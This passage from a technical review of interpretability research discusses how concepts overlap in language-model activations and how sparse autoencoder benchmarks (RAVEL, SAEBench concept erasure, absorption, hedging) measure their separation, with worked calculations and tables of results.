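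For some pairs of attributes, none of the five supervised methods could change one without changing the other. Editing a city's country also changed its language, and editing its latitude also changed its longitude, although language and continent could be separated. The cause may be how the network stores or uses these facts, not necessarily a flaw in the methods. If a network infers a city's language from its country, changing Paris's country to Japan should change its language too. RAVEL counts this as a side effect, even though the inference would be sensible.

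RAVEL is more lenient than the intervention matrix because it counts a side effect only if it changes the network's answer, whereas the matrix counts every shift in log-odds, however small. RAVEL is also more realistic because it inserts values that the network produced for a real input, which avoids the extreme activations of strong steering.

### Removing a concept from a classifier

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced two tests that remove concepts by setting latents to zero. Both are now part of SAEBench, a widely used set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders.

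Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong concept along with the right one. For example, the researchers train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it can rely on gender. They then set the latents most strongly associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on biographies with all four combinations of gender and profession. The score is the fraction of the possible improvement that this achieves:

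(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on profession alone − accuracy before).

If removal raises accuracy from 65 to 80 percent and a classifier trained on profession alone reaches 95 percent, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation needs no biased data. The researchers train one probe for each of several related classes, such as four professions. They then set the latents that matter most for one class to zero and measure how much accuracy each probe loses. The score for that class is its own probe's loss minus the average loss of the other probes. If zeroing the nurse latents lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and that of the others by 3 on average, the score is 0.17. The final score is the average over all classes.

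Removing a concept is a stricter test than steering of whether researchers have found all the latents that represent it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that steering a few important latents can change a network's behaviour even if many others also represent the concept. Setting latents to zero eliminates the concept only if researchers include every latent that represents it.

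However, both tests measure effects on a classifier that reads the SAE's output, without running the rest of the network. They can show that an SAE represents two concepts in separate groups of latents, but RAVEL is the only one of the three benchmarks that tests whether the network uses the concepts separately.

Unlike the original, the SAEBench version of RAVEL learns which latents to transfer from one entity to the other, and training rewards both making the intended change and preserving other attributes. A supervised method scored 0.87 on this version, which gives an idea of what is achievable.

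### How reliable are the scores?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six SAEBench scores: the three intervention scores, a score for how well a language model can describe latents, and two versions of sparse probing. Sparse probing trains a classifier on the few latents most informative about a concept. The newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five.

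The audit began by running each benchmark five times, with different random seeds, on the same SAE, which had about 65,000 latents and came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The last column of the table shows the smallest statistically reliable difference between the scores of two SAEs with one run each. This threshold is 3.93 times the standard deviation, a large factor because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

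| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| RAVEL, isolation | 0.736 | 0.018 | 0.071 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
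| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference between two scores was almost as large as the score itself. With 10 latents, the usual setting in the audit, the standard deviation was 39 percent of the mean.

Chanin then followed two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, with 50 or 100 active latents, through training on 1.5 billion tokens. A good score should rise as an SAE improves, or at least not fall, but both removal scores fell for all four SAEs whenever the test removed 50 or more latents. When the test removed only 10 latents, targeted probe perturbation rose slightly for all four, while spurious correlation removal fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

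This seems to contradict the original tests, in which Karvonen and colleagues removed up to 50 latents and found that both scores rose on average during training. But their SAEs trained on only about 200 million tokens, and in the first 20 million they gained 85 percent of their final score for spurious correlation removal. Chanin calculated the trends from 100 million tokens onward. Both results could be right if the scores rise quickly at first and then slowly decline. In that case, the early rise is weak evidence of whether the scores can identify the better of two well-trained SAEs.

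Another early warning about targeted probe perturbation came in March 2025, when Karvonen and colleagues updated their online post on SAEBench. They compared SAEs for a trained network with SAEs for the same network with random weights. The SAEs for the trained network generally scored much better, except on targeted probe perturbation. Karvonen and colleagues cautioned that the comparison on this test is unreliable because probes on the random network start from a much lower accuracy.

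Chanin checked validity directly on the artificial SynthSAEBench data, where the true concept directions are known. The audit compared 35 trained SAEs of five types, each with 4,096 latents, with a perfect SAE. The perfect SAE's decoder consisted of the 4,096 most frequent true directions, and its latents gave the exact value of each concept. On spurious correlation removal with 10 latents, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

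One possible reason is that the test removes a fixed number of latents. If it removes ten and one of them represents gender perfectly, the other nine represent something else, and removing them can only hurt the score. An SAE that spreads gender over ten latents would not have this problem. This explanation would also fit the results for larger numbers of latents. Among the 35 trained SAEs, the rank correlation between the score and the match with the true directions was 0.65 with 10 latents, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500, where SAEs that matched the true directions better tended to score worse.

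Even the result for 10 latents depended on the data. Across three variations of the artificial data, with five trained SAEs each, the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. With 10 latents on the original data, targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03, so it did not indicate how well the SAEs matched the true directions. Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs.

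Sparse probing did better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the SAEs could be expected to represent. In the audit, sae-probes was the most reliable of the six scores, although its larger set of real datasets has no counterpart in the artificial data. But neither version tests what happens when a latent changes. Chanin showed this by shuffling an SAE's decoder directions, so that each latent was active on the same inputs as before but wrote another latent's direction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.88, even though steering with such an SAE would be useless.

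RAVEL's disentangle score is the only intervention benchmark score that passed the audit. It was stable between reruns and rose during training. It was also one of seven scores out of 34 that could distinguish four similar Matryoshka SAEs, and the other six were reconstruction or sae-probes scores. Shuffling the decoder lowered the disentangle score from 0.70 to 0.29. Part of this drop reflects general damage to the network's answers, because an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Chanin could not check RAVEL against known directions because the benchmark needs a language model that answers questions.

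The stability of the disentangle score also hides a trade-off between the two scores it averages, cause and isolation, which both varied far more between reruns. If they varied independently, their mean would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but the measured value was 0.001. The two scores must therefore move in opposite directions, so a rerun that changes the target attribute more often also disturbs the others more often. Two SAEs with the same disentangle score can differ considerably in their side effects, and comparing their selectivity requires the separate cause and isolation scores, averaged over several runs.

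## Which concepts overlap most, and does the overlap do harm?

Some overlap between concept directions is useful. Which concepts overlap depends largely on how often each occurs in the training data and how often they occur together. Overlap that follows these patterns can make a reading of a concept more accurate, but it can mislead on inputs that break them.

### Concepts that occur together

Elhage and colleagues trained the toy network described earlier on independent concepts, and also on two kinds of dependent ones. In a correlated set, all concepts are zero or non-zero together, but their non-zero values are independent. In an anticorrelated set, at most one concept is non-zero at a time.

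In two dimensions, the network placed the members of each pair at right angles when the two pairs were correlated, and in opposite directions when they were anticorrelated. Both arrangements keep the loss low. Members of a correlated pair are always active together, so any overlap would distort both readings every time. Members of an anticorrelated pair are never active together, and the ReLU removes the negative reading that one causes in the other.

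The same pattern appeared when the network had to fit two correlated sets of ten concepts into ten dimensions. The directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, and almost all the overlap was between the sets. By the earlier formula, d(d − m)/m, the squared overlaps of 20 directions in ten dimensions add up to at least 20, and two complete sets of ten orthogonal directions reach this minimum. The arrangement therefore has as little total overlap as possible, and the overlap falls between concepts that are rarely active on the same input. If language models do the same, the concepts active in one kind of text could interfere very little with each other, even in a layer with more concepts than dimensions.

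When space was tighter, correlated concepts did overlap. Given three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the network arranged the six directions in a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. It did this only when concepts were active on less than about 5 percent of inputs. As they became more common, the network began to merge pairs, storing the sum of two concepts along one direction and discarding their difference. When they were active on 25 to 50 percent of inputs, it merged all three pairs. Merging is the most harmful kind of overlap, because no decoder can recover the two values separately.

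### When overlap improves a reading

Overlap can also supply part of the correct value. Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents three concepts: French text, Spanish text and text in a Romance language. Suppose also that every Romance text in the data is either French or Spanish. The layer can then use three directions for which the readings are

French: ⅔ f₁ − ⅓ f₂ + ⅓ f₃,

Spanish: −⅓ f₁ + ⅔ f₂ + ⅓ f₃,

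Romance: ⅓ f₁ + ⅓ f₂ + ⅔ f₃,

where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the values of the three concepts. Every pair of directions has an overlap of 0.5 or −0.5. Yet a French text, with values 1, 0 and 1, gives readings of exactly 1, 0 and 1. Each concept's own direction supplies two thirds of its reading, and the cross-talk supplies the rest.

Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. They show that it can be exact in a network without a ReLU if the concept values vary in no more than m independent ways. The cross-talk on concept i then equals (1 − |wᵢ|²)fᵢ, the part of the value fᵢ that the concept's own direction leaves out.

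To test the idea on realistic correlations, they trained the toy network to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words occurred in passages of Wikipedia text. Words with related meanings formed clusters, and the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. The months' directions were not orthogonal, but a linear decoder still explained 98 percent of their variance. "Christmas" lay near "December", so the presence of "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". When all twelve months occurred in a passage, their contributions to that reading nearly cancelled and did not falsely indicate "Christmas".

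The network relied mostly on context to reconstruct rarer words. When "Beatles" was the only active word, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real passages, which often included band members' surnames, it explained more than half of the word's variance. Context improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the passages that contained "Beatles". When related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false positive.

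This help becomes a disadvantage when a word appears in an unusual context. For example, "Christmas" on its own produced a reading of only 0.2 instead of 1. Even words whose variance the network explained poorly (R² below 0.3) formed sensible clusters. A direction close to those of related concepts is therefore weak evidence that the network represents the concept itself accurately, because the network may have learned only what usually accompanies that concept.

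### What separates the two outcomes

Whether correlated concepts end up orthogonal or overlapping depends first on the form of the correlation. In the correlated pairs that Elhage and colleagues used, the two values are independent whenever the concepts are active, so their correlation stays below 0.75. At least an eighth of a pair's variance therefore lies in the difference between the values, which the network loses if it merges the pair. In ordinary text, a few broad topics account for much of the variation among thousands of words, so many words can share directions with little loss.

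The width of the layer matters too. Prieto and colleagues generated 12 concepts that tended to occur with their neighbours in a yearly cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the concepts in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12 it gave each concept its own dimension.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, also favours sharing. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires each represented direction to have a length of about one, so the squared weights add up to about d. The shared solution requires a total of only m. For 10,000 words (d) in 200 dimensions (m), that is one-fiftieth as much. In the word experiment, the clusters were clear at width 200 and weaker at width 800, but weight decay restored them at width 800.

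Both outcomes can occur in one layer. At width 800, with a recovery threshold of 0.5, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. Constructive overlap was therefore not enough to recover most of the words the network represented.

Some orderly arrangements do not come from correlation. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add numbers modulo 113. No pair of numbers occurred together more often than any other, but the numbers still formed circles because the calculation required their sines and cosines. A circle in the activations is therefore a sign of constructive overlap only if neighbouring concepts also tend to occur together in the data.

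### Directions that follow human associations

Language models have similar overlaps between scales of meaning, such as soft–hard and kind–cruel. Two studies compared these overlaps with a survey in which 1,750 people rated 360 words, with about 24 ratings for each word on each scale. For each scale, they estimated an axis in the model by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible".

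Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied the vectors that Gemma 3 models assign to tokens before the first layer. They compared these vectors with a survey in which people rated words on 28 scales, using the 301 survey words that were single tokens. A word's position along a scale's axis in the model correlated with its human rating at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. In the 12-billion-parameter model, many pairs of axes overlapped by less than 0.05, but many others overlapped by 0.1 to 0.3. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by 0.03. Axes tended to overlap more when their scales were more strongly correlated in the survey (a correlation of 0.76), so if people tend to rate soft things as kind, the axes for softness and kindness tend to point in similar directions.

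The same pattern appears deeper in the network. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) examined 32 axes in the middle layers of two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. Three principal components accounted for more than 45 percent of the variance among the axes in the smaller model and more than 33 percent in the larger one. If the axes were orthogonal and equal in length, three components would account for about 9 percent. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that three dimensions also explain much of how people rate words: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive.

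Part of this overlap may come from how the researchers estimated the axes. "Kind" and "cruel" differ in goodness as well as kindness, so the difference between their vectors probably contains both. As in the earlier example of tone and topic, two such differences can overlap even if the network stores the underlying concepts along orthogonal directions. But researchers often use averaged differences like these for steering, so the overlap has practical consequences.

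Both studies tested those consequences by shifting a word along one axis and asking the model to judge it on another. For example, Kozlowski and colleagues moved "winter" towards "beautiful" by 35 percent of the length of its vector, then asked whether the model associated it more with "kind" or "cruel". Side effects increased roughly in proportion to the overlap between the two axes, as expected if later layers read the scales linearly. They were largest in the smallest Gemma model, where they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned axes.

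Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same relationship in the Llama models' middle layers. They changed the activations only at the word's own tokens, so steering could not directly force the model's answer. Side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the intended effects were also about ten times smaller. They therefore attribute the smaller side effects to the larger model's resistance to steering, not to greater independence between its concepts.

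### Why orthogonality is not always the right target

If overlap reflects real associations, removing it can make the directions less accurate. Kozlowski and colleagues tested this with whitening, the transformation that Park and colleagues used to separate concepts, and found that it lowered the average correlation between word positions and human ratings by about 20 percent. They connect this result to a 1986 argument by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart that overlapping representations let a network generalise, because what it learns about one concept carries over to related ones. This would not happen if all the concepts were orthogonal.

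The right amount of overlap therefore depends on the purpose. Someone studying what a model associates with kindness should leave the overlap in place. But making a text kinder without making it softer requires a direction that leaves the softness reading unchanged, even if that direction matches human ratings less well. An overlap can also be meaningful but unwanted. Earlier research on word vectors found that the angles between such axes reflect gender bias as well as ordinary meaning.

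### Does more data separate a rare concept?

How often a concept occurs also seems to affect how much it overlaps with others. In the word experiment, the months became nearly orthogonal at a smaller width than the rarer Roman numerals, and a later section describes a similar pattern in wider networks. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect directly by varying how much data a network saw about one group of concepts. The paper defines a concept's entanglement as its largest absolute overlap with any other concept. The mean maximum absolute cosine is the average of this quantity.

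Li and colleagues used a toy four-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a width of four. It learned 12 repeating sequences from three sources, and they varied one source's share of the training data. They trained ten networks on each mixture and estimated the directions with probes. When that source was rare, its sequences were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply and approached the level of the rest, about 0.8.

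That level is still high. The Welch bound for 12 directions in four dimensions is 0.43, and 12 random directions would average about 0.84. With more data, the rare sequences became as well separated as the common ones, but even the common ones were hardly better separated than random directions.

Li and colleagues then asked whether adding toxic text to a language model's training data would make toxicity easier to control. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text and added posts from the forum 4chan, varying their share of the data from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points. The mixtures ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each.

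Probes for toxicity were slightly more accurate in the model with 25 percent 4chan data than in the one with none. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average gain across attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points. More heads also had highly accurate probes, which matters because the steering method changes only the 30 heads with the most accurate probes.

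The table compares models trained on no 4chan data with models trained on 10 percent 4chan data. Toxicity is an automatic rating, from 0 to 100, of the model's responses to prompts from two datasets, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. The last column is the model's prediction error on ordinary web text, which rises when steering damages the model's general abilities.

| 4chan data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction error |
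|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| None | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| None | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10 percent | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10 percent | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10 percent | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10 percent | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model. With steering of the same strength, it was less toxic on both datasets, but medium and strong steering also did more damage to its predictions, so comparing settings with similar damage is fairer. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model still had a large advantage, since weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, with much less damage. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the advantage nearly disappeared. Medium steering of the 4chan model gave a toxicity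 of 14.3 at an error of 2.85, while strong steering of the clean model gave 13.3 at 2.88. Steered toxicity on ToxiGen began to rise again once 4chan posts exceeded 10 percent of the training data.

Li and colleagues did not apply their entanglement measure to Olmo, so these runs do not show that toxicity became less entangled. More toxic examples could make toxicity easier to detect and steer by strengthening its signal, without changing its angle to other concepts. Only the toy experiment directly links frequency to overlap.

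### Predicting errors from overlap

If overlap is harmful, a network should make more mistakes when it has to combine concepts whose directions overlap. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such mistakes without running the network on the combined question. For "the birth year of the author of *1984*", they compared the network's activations on two simpler questions, one about the author of *1984* and one about George Orwell's birth year. They kept only combined questions for which the network answered both parts correctly, so that missing knowledge could not explain the failures.

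The interference score is the largest sum of absolute overlaps between any one direction and the others in the question, divided by the number of directions. For two directions, this is half their absolute overlap. A second task tested whether the score could predict if the network would recall a fact in another language. It combined the fact, represented by the activation on an English question, with a set of directions that represented the other language.

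They evaluated these predictions by ranking questions from highest to lowest interference and measuring how well the ranking put failures first, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the failure rate for a random one. The table shows the two-hop results and some of the multilingual ones.

| Task | Network | Ranking by interference | Random ranking |
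|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Two-hop questions | OLMo-7B | 0.836 | 0.786 |
| Two-hop questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.699 | 0.603 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.419 | 0.219 |
| Facts in Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.769 | 0.710 |
| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.226 | 0.237 |

Ranking by interference did better than a random ranking in all ten languages for Llama-3.2-3B. It also did better in 19 of 20 further combinations of language and network, and 18 of those 19 differences were significant. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this network learned many facts directly in Chinese, so it would not need to combine an English fact with a language.

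The predictions are useful but far from precise. For two-hop questions in Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between interference and a correct answer was only −0.21, and even that depended on a correction for question type. Activations formed large clusters by prompt type and task, so Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average before computing the angles. Without this step, the correlation was +0.18 and the ranking was slightly worse than random, at 0.778. The correction is well justified, because higher interference predicted more errors within individual pairs of clusters even without it. But the raw angles did not predict errors across different types of question.

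Rarity is another possible explanation, because rare concepts may both overlap more and be harder to combine. Lu and colleagues could check this only in small transformers trained on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice", where they knew all the training data. In 11 of 13 settings, interference correlated more strongly with correct answers than did the frequency of the concepts or how often they occurred together. In one of these settings, a network of width 64, the correlations were −0.22 for interference, −0.07 for frequency and −0.10 for co-occurrence.

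They also trained networks on identical SCAN data with different random seeds and kept 75 that still made enough errors to study. If the data alone determined which commands were hard, a network's own interference scores would predict its errors no better than another network's scores. On average, a network's own scores ranked 42nd out of 75, from worst to best, at predicting its errors, compared with 38th by chance. The difference is statistically significant but small, so most of what the scores predict seems to be common to networks trained on the same data.

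The evidence that overlap causes the errors is indirect, because Lu and colleagues did not change the angles to see whether the errors changed too. The relationship also weakened among roughly the tenth of two-hop questions with the highest interference, where accuracy in OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B did not rise steadily as interference fell. Lu and colleagues suggest that some of these concepts may overlap constructively, as in the experiments of Prieto and colleagues. Lu's score can't distinguish constructive from harmful overlap, because it includes neither the sign of the overlap nor how often the concepts occur together.

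## Does a larger dictionary separate concepts better?

Enlarging the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) changes only how the network is described. A larger dictionary captures more of what the activations contain, but it also leaves more room for two errors. Splitting spreads one concept over several latents, and absorption leaves a general latent inactive where a more specific one is active. A dictionary that is too small can merge correlated concepts in one latent, an error called hedging. All three errors can lower the training loss, because training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents, whether or not the latents match the network's concepts.

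### Splitting one concept and combining two

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite an early example of splitting. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a larger dictionary had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

A calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose the activation on base64 text is w + 0.5uᵢ, where w is common to all such text and u₁, u₂ and u₃ mark the three kinds. All four are orthogonal unit vectors. A single latent along w leaves a squared error of 0.25. Three latents, one along each w + 0.5uᵢ, reduce the error to zero, and still only one is active at a time. Any two of these latents have an overlap of 0.8, although w, u₁, u₂ and u₃ are orthogonal.

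The training objective does not limit this process to distinctions that the network uses. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly, using one active latent for each, and still explain nothing.

Splitting a concept across latents can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found that an SAE for Gemma-2-2B had one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Anyone who wants to detect the letter can use both.

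Splitting a concept is more troublesome when the parts have no clear meaning. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Only a few properties matter for the answer, and one of them, the order of the two names, has just two values. SAEs trained on activations from this task tended to represent binary concepts with far more than two latents, many of which had no clear interpretation. Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect in small artificial models, so it is not peculiar to GPT-2. They also built dictionaries from labels, and these controlled the network better than the SAEs did.

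Training can also reward combining concepts that are independent. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and shape, can describe every coloured shape, but two must be active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one must be active. Suppose the concept directions are orthogonal, every latent direction has length one, and training penalises the sum of latent values. The penalty for a blue square is then 1 + 1 = 2 with separate latents and about 1.41 with a single "blue square" latent. With ten colours and ten shapes, the combined description needs 100 latents instead of 20, so it requires a larger dictionary. The "blue square" and "blue circle" latents have an overlap of 0.5, because both contain the direction for blue.

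### Absorption

Absorption happens when one concept implies another. The token "short" starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent concept and "short" is the child. Chanin and colleagues prove that an SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by having the child's latent also represent the parent, so that the parent's latent stays off when the child is present. This holds even if the two concept directions are orthogonal.

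Suppose the parent concept has direction w₁ and the child concept has direction w₂, both unit vectors. Both concepts are present on 20 percent of inputs, the parent alone on 30 percent, and neither on the remaining 50 percent. The obvious solution has one latent for each concept. In the absorbed solution, the parent's latent measures the activation along w₁ − w₂, and the child's latent adds w₁ + w₂ to the reconstruction.

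| Input | Probability | Latent values, separate | Latent values, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 0.3 | parent 1, child 0 | parent 1, child 0 |
| Parent and child | 0.2 | parent 1, child 1 | parent 0, child 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | parent 0, child 0 | parent 0, child 0 |

Both solutions reconstruct every input exactly. When both concepts are present, the parent's reading in the absorbed solution is 1 − 1 = 0, and the child's latent supplies both directions by itself. The average penalty falls from

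0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.7 to 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5.

Training can also reach this solution gradually. If the child's latent writes w₂ + δw₁ and the parent's latent reads along w₁ − δw₂, reconstruction stays perfect for every δ between 0 and 1, and the penalty is 0.2(2 − δ) + 0.3, which falls steadily as δ increases.

The calculation lets the child's decoder direction grow to a length of 1.41, but many SAEs fix all decoder directions at length one. The child's latent then needs a value of 1.41 instead of 1. Absorption still lowers the penalty, but only to about 0.58. With absorption, the two decoder directions overlap by 0.71, so measuring entanglement by the angles between latents would show a strong overlap that the network does not have.

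Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training an SAE with four latents on four orthogonal concepts in 50 dimensions. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept could occur only together with another, its parent, the SAE absorbed the parent. The SAE had one latent per concept, so a wrong dictionary size did not cause the absorption.

Absorption can also be partial. In a version where the parent concept's strength varied, the parent's latent had an activation of 1 when the parent was present alone, but only 0.22 when parent and child both had the value 1. When the child was present and the parent's value fell to 0.75, the parent's latent did not activate. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when the child occurred without the parent 5 percent of the time.

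In Gemma-2-2B, one latent in an SAE with about 16,000 latents seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was not active on "short", but a latent for that word was. The decoder direction of the "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for the letter, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But its activation was about five times as high, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero strongly reduced the network's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the probe direction from this latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect, so the effect had come from the absorbed direction.

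As a result, zeroing the main "starts with S" latent leaves that concept intact on the word "short", and steering with the "short" latent also adds "starts with S". This side effect comes from the dictionary and would occur even if the network represented the two concepts separately.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with about 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and in SAEs with fewer active latents. A larger dictionary has more room for latents that respond to single words, and each of these can absorb the general concepts the word implies. The test probably underestimated these rates, because it counted only cases where the main latents were completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominated.

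### Hedging

A smaller dictionary avoids some of this, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with fewer latents than there are concepts mixes correlated concepts together. The mixing comes from the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty, and gets worse as the dictionary shrinks.

The parent and child from the absorption example also show how hedging works. Suppose the SAE has only one latent, with no bias and no sparsity penalty. If the latent points along the parent direction, it reconstructs the parent perfectly and misses the child, which gives an average squared error of 0.2. If it points along (2w₁ + w₂)/√5, it makes a squared error of 0.2 on inputs with the parent alone and 0.2 on inputs with both. The average error is then

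0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.1,

half of what it was, and this is the best a single latent can do. The latent now represents neither concept cleanly. If the two concepts never occurred together, and one was present on 30 percent of inputs and the other on 20 percent, the best single latent would point exactly along the more frequent one.

Adding a second latent removes the reason for hedging, because two latents can reconstruct every input exactly. But it also makes absorption possible, and the sparsity penalty favours absorption, so the larger dictionary replaces hedging with absorption.

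In a real network, both errors can occur in the same dictionary. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso consider it almost certain that an SAE for a language model has fewer latents than the model has concepts, and that many of those concepts are correlated. If so, a dictionary large enough to split some common concepts can still be too small for the rest.

### From 4,000 latents to a million

SAEBench shows the net effect of these errors. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. Each SAE had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and all of them saw the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The table summarises how the results changed as the dictionary grew, for Gemma-2-2B SAEs with 40 to 200 active latents.

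| Score | Most SAE types | Matryoshka SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive performance kept after reconstruction | Improves | Improves |
| Accuracy of descriptions of latents | Improves | Improves |
| Absorption | Worsens | Worsens slightly |
| Spurious correlation removal | Worsens | Generally improves |

The first score measures how well the network still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. The second tests whether a language model can use a written description of a latent to predict when it will be active. The absorption score adapts the first-letter test and also counts partial absorption. For each token, it divides the absorbing latents' contribution to the letter's direction by the total contribution of the absorbing and main latents. If the main latent supplies 0.2 of the direction and the absorbing latents supply 0.8, the token's score is 0.8.

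Spurious correlation removal is the weaker evidence of decline, because it covers only a few labelled concepts and the earlier audit of SAEBench scores cast doubt on its validity. Another objection is that removing a fixed number of latents affects a smaller share of a larger dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 5 to 500 latents removed, and most SAE types still got worse as the dictionary grew. However, the ReLU SAEs also improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents in this test, though their scores remained the lowest of any type.

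The absorption result is better supported, since it agrees with the earlier measurements and follows from the mechanism. But it covers only one family of concepts, the first letters of words. Undertraining of the larger dictionaries could also contribute. With 80 latents active per token, training on 500 million tokens activates each latent about ten million times on average in a dictionary of 4,096, but only about 600,000 times in one of 65,536.

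The pattern continued in the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents. For both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, larger dictionaries preserved predictions better and had latents that were easier to describe, but absorption and both concept-removal scores got worse.

### Why cleaner latents can make concepts harder to isolate

These results need not conflict, because "better separated" can describe either latents or concepts. Some scores measure how coherent the inputs that activate a latent are, while others measure how completely a few latents capture a concept. Splitting latents improves the first kind of score and worsens the second.

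Suppose a monosemanticity score rates a latent by the average similarity of the images that activate it. If two images of the same dog breed have a similarity of 0.8, two images of different breeds have 0.5, and there are ten equally common breeds, a latent for all dogs scores 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53. If a larger dictionary replaces it with ten latents, one for each breed, each scores 0.8. But a researcher who uses one of these latents to detect dogs finds only a tenth of them, and one who wants to remove the concept of dogs has to find all ten latents.

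Monosemanticity can therefore rise with dictionary size, in vision or language, without contradicting SAEBench's results on absorption and removal. The score can rise without revealing anything new about the network, since the ten breeds may already have been distinguishable in the activations. It also doesn't measure absorption, because a "starts with S" latent that fails to activate on "short" is still active only on words that start with S, so its activating inputs look as coherent as before.

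Scores that start from a concept can also hide splitting. For example, when completeness uses the dictionary size as the base of its logarithm, splitting a concept across the same number of features lowers the score less in a larger dictionary. A fair comparison of dictionaries needs both precision and recall.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian dolls, respond to these errors by training dictionaries of several sizes inside one another. The sizes n₁ < n₂ < … < n define prefixes of a single ordered list of latents. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) writes the main part of the loss as

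the sum over all sizes nⱼ of |h − (the reconstruction from the first nⱼ latents)|².

The first n₁ latents therefore have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can without help from the others. Later latents add detail.

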